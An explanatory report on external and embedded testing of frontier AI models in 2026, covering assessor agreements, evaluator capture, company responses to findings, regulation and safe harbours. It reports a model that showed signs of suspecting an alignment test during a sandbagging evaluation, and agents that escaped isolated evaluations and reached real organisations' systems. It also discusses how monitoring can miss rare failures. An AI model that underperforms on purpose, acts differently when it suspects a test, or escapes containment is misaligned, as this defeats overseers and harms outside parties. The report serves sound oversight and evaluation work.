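Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose after being told that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The scores alone therefore make the result look more reassuring than the evidence supports.

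### Testing the final version or working inside the company

Most external testing so far has been brief and done when a model is nearly ready for release. An embedded evaluator works at the developer for weeks or months, ideally with nearly the same access as an employee.

| | Short test of the final version | Embedded evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tester examines | The product that users will get | Training, internal use, monitoring and staff decisions |
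| What it is best at finding | Failures that an attacker or user could trigger | Problems that arise during development, and their causes |
| What it tends to miss | Incidents before release, and behaviour that the model hides in tests | Faults that a late change introduces after the evaluators have left |
| What the developer controls | Notice, time and the version | Which records and people the evaluators reach, and often what they publish |

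In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026), Apollo Research argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that external testers need access equivalent to an employee's. A further post, of 1 October, sets out four claims that a developer should have to support before anyone accepts that a model is not scheming, and argues that checking them requires persistent, deep access.

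Apollo Research also gives reasons for having outsiders check developers' claims. A developer cannot reasonably publish the details of its training, but an outsider could review them and report only a conclusion, which would give the developer's claim some credibility without revealing secrets. Apollo Research also argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside organisation can spread the cost of those skills across several developers. In May it had already argued that external evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, because models are getting better at recognising tests (Apollo Research, 2026).

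Apollo has an obvious interest in this argument. It intends to carry out such assessments itself, it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and in November it became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Its point about timing is still hard to dispute, because testing a finished model can't stop something that happened during development. Apollo's interest gives more reason to doubt its claim that the work needs a specialist firm.

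On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The table gives the scope of each agreement as Mowshowitz, Mother Jones and OpenAI describe it.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI approving the staff they may speak to |
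| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent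 at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements as a first step but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

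### Access without evidence, and the risk of capture

Better access would not be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection and discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in.

Suppose an embedded evaluator can open all 2 million logs of the email assistant's internal use, and the assistant did something seriously wrong in 20 of them. If she reads 5,000 logs chosen at random, she has only a 5% chance of seeing any of the 20. She could truthfully report that she had unrestricted access and found nothing. To do better, she has to search selectively, which usually means relying on the developer's own monitoring system to flag suspicious logs. A fault in that system would hide the same failures from both her and the developer. She can check for such a fault by planting known failures and counting how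 many the system catches.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident ran into this problem. The outside researchers had six days on site, and Mother Jones reports that there was so much material they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with, in their words, "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More days or a narrower question would have helped.

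Long stays inside a company also make evaluators dependent on it. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An embedded evaluator has more to lose than a visitor, because she has built a team around an arrangement the developer can decline to renew. She may also come to share her colleagues' assumptions, which the developer hired her partly to question. After four months of reading the email assistant's design documents, for example, she may take it for granted that users read every draft.

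This kind of capture is a risk, though no one has measured it in AI evaluation. The developer can guard against it at little cost by paying the whole fee in advance, fixing the length of the stay, and changing evaluators between releases. It can also keep a separate tester who never sees the internal documents and who tests the final version from the outside. The email assistant's developer has only 300 hours, so it should buy that outside test first, since even a small embedded team would use up the hours in a few weeks. A company training its own frontier model has reason to pay for both an embedded team and an outside test.

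### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether external testing changes anything. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, then looked for public evidence of a response.

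| Step | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings led to such a response. Governments did little more, as the researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and just one case involved binding action.

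The 86% of serious findings with no documented response includes any weakness that a developer repaired quietly, or announced as repaired without mentioning who had found it. Security teams often have good reasons not to describe a weakness in detail. The share of serious findings that led to no change could therefore be much lower than 86%, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much lower.

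But an undocumented repair gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to trust a product, and even a public statement may leave doubt. After the pilot review by METR and Redwood, OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The email assistant's contract should require a written reply to each serious finding within, say, 30 days, and reserve some of the tester's hours for checking repairs. At half an hour per case, 30 of the 300 hours would allow 60 checks.

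Casper, Singh and colleagues compare evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The comparison helps explain the result, because most AI evaluators lack a regulator's usual power to demand an answer.

### Keeping the tests contained

External testers also have a duty to people outside the contract. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to stay inside simulated environments. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three such cases, involving test environments supplied by a third party. Two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed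 anything until it told them.

Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations. That was a reasonable precaution, but a halt also stops outsiders from producing evidence about one of the most dangerous things the models can do.

In a statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described similar incidents at two outside testers. Irregular, a security company, told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in its setup left them connected, and a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. At AISI, the testers deliberately switched on internet access to make the exercise realistic. They told the agents which systems were out of bounds but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI counted 19 events that went beyond the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another laboratory. Its monitoring flagged the activity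 three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but developers now run so many evaluations that rare accidents become likely, and the victims never agreed to take part. The two outside incidents had different causes. Better isolation would have prevented Irregular's incident, while AISI needed clearer instructions, faster detection, or both.

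OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, password handling, monitoring, stopping conditions, and incident notification. Tests of the email assistant need the same terms on a smaller scale. Testers should use mailboxes and addresses they own, so that a successful attack only sends a fake contract to a test address. They should confirm the isolation themselves before the first run rather than rely on a diagram, and name a person with the authority to stop the test at any hour.

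SC Media also suggests that if a tester discovers months later that its environment had a fault, the client should have the right to learn whether its own runs were affected. Few contracts seem to cover this. The tester would have to record which version and configuration each run used. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario, which shows that one mistake can affect several companies' results. Such a fault can also invalidate the findings, because a model with internet access may have looked up answers that the tester thought the model had worked out.

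### The rules in December 2026

External testing of AI models remains largely voluntary. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models if those models could pose systemic risks. The code allows exceptions, for instance when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. There are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so some developers might need the second exception.

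Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which NPR overlooked when it reported that no law makes third-party evaluation compulsory. But an audit need not involve new tests, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without trying to make the model fail. California's contribution is a registry of auditors, which can help developers find an auditor and help the public identify one, but is a poor substitute for terms on access, time and publication.

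The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord has already had some effect, as OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of meeting its commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). But a company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can still narrow the scope of the next assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" and that only a legal mandate, including one on how extensive evaluations should be, would change this.

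### Researchers whom nobody invited

All these arrangements cover testers whom the developer has chosen. Other people test products on their own initiative, and they have the most independence and the least protection. Suppose a university researcher opens an ordinary account on the email assistant and sends it hostile messages to see whether it will leak documents. The terms of service may forbid this. The developer could close her account, which would end the study, or threaten to sue, which might stop her from publishing her results.

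Participants at the 2024 workshop called for safe harbours to protect such work. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Software companies have offered similar protection for years through programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws, but Freedom to Tinker noted that general-purpose AI systems had no equivalent infrastructure at the time.

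The EU code now contains a partial version. Its signatories commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who test their models and publish the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone and following a disclosure procedure. This commitment covers only signatories' models with systemic risk, so it would not protect the researcher if the email assistant's small developer objected.

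The developer can offer the protection in a page of plain terms. Researchers may attack their own accounts and mailboxes, must not read anyone else's mail, and should report a serious flaw 30 days before publishing it. In return, the developer promises not to sue them or close their accounts. The promise cannot bind prosecutors, the company that supplies the underlying model, or a stranger whose mail server a researcher damages by mistake.

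Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that when a flaw lies in a model that many products use, researchers have no clear rule about whether to tell the model's developer, the companies that build on it, or both. If a researcher finds that the email assistant leaks documents because of a weakness in its language model, other companies' assistants probably share the weakness. The email assistant's developer should therefore publish an address for reports and agree with its model supplier, before the first report arrives, on who will warn the other companies.
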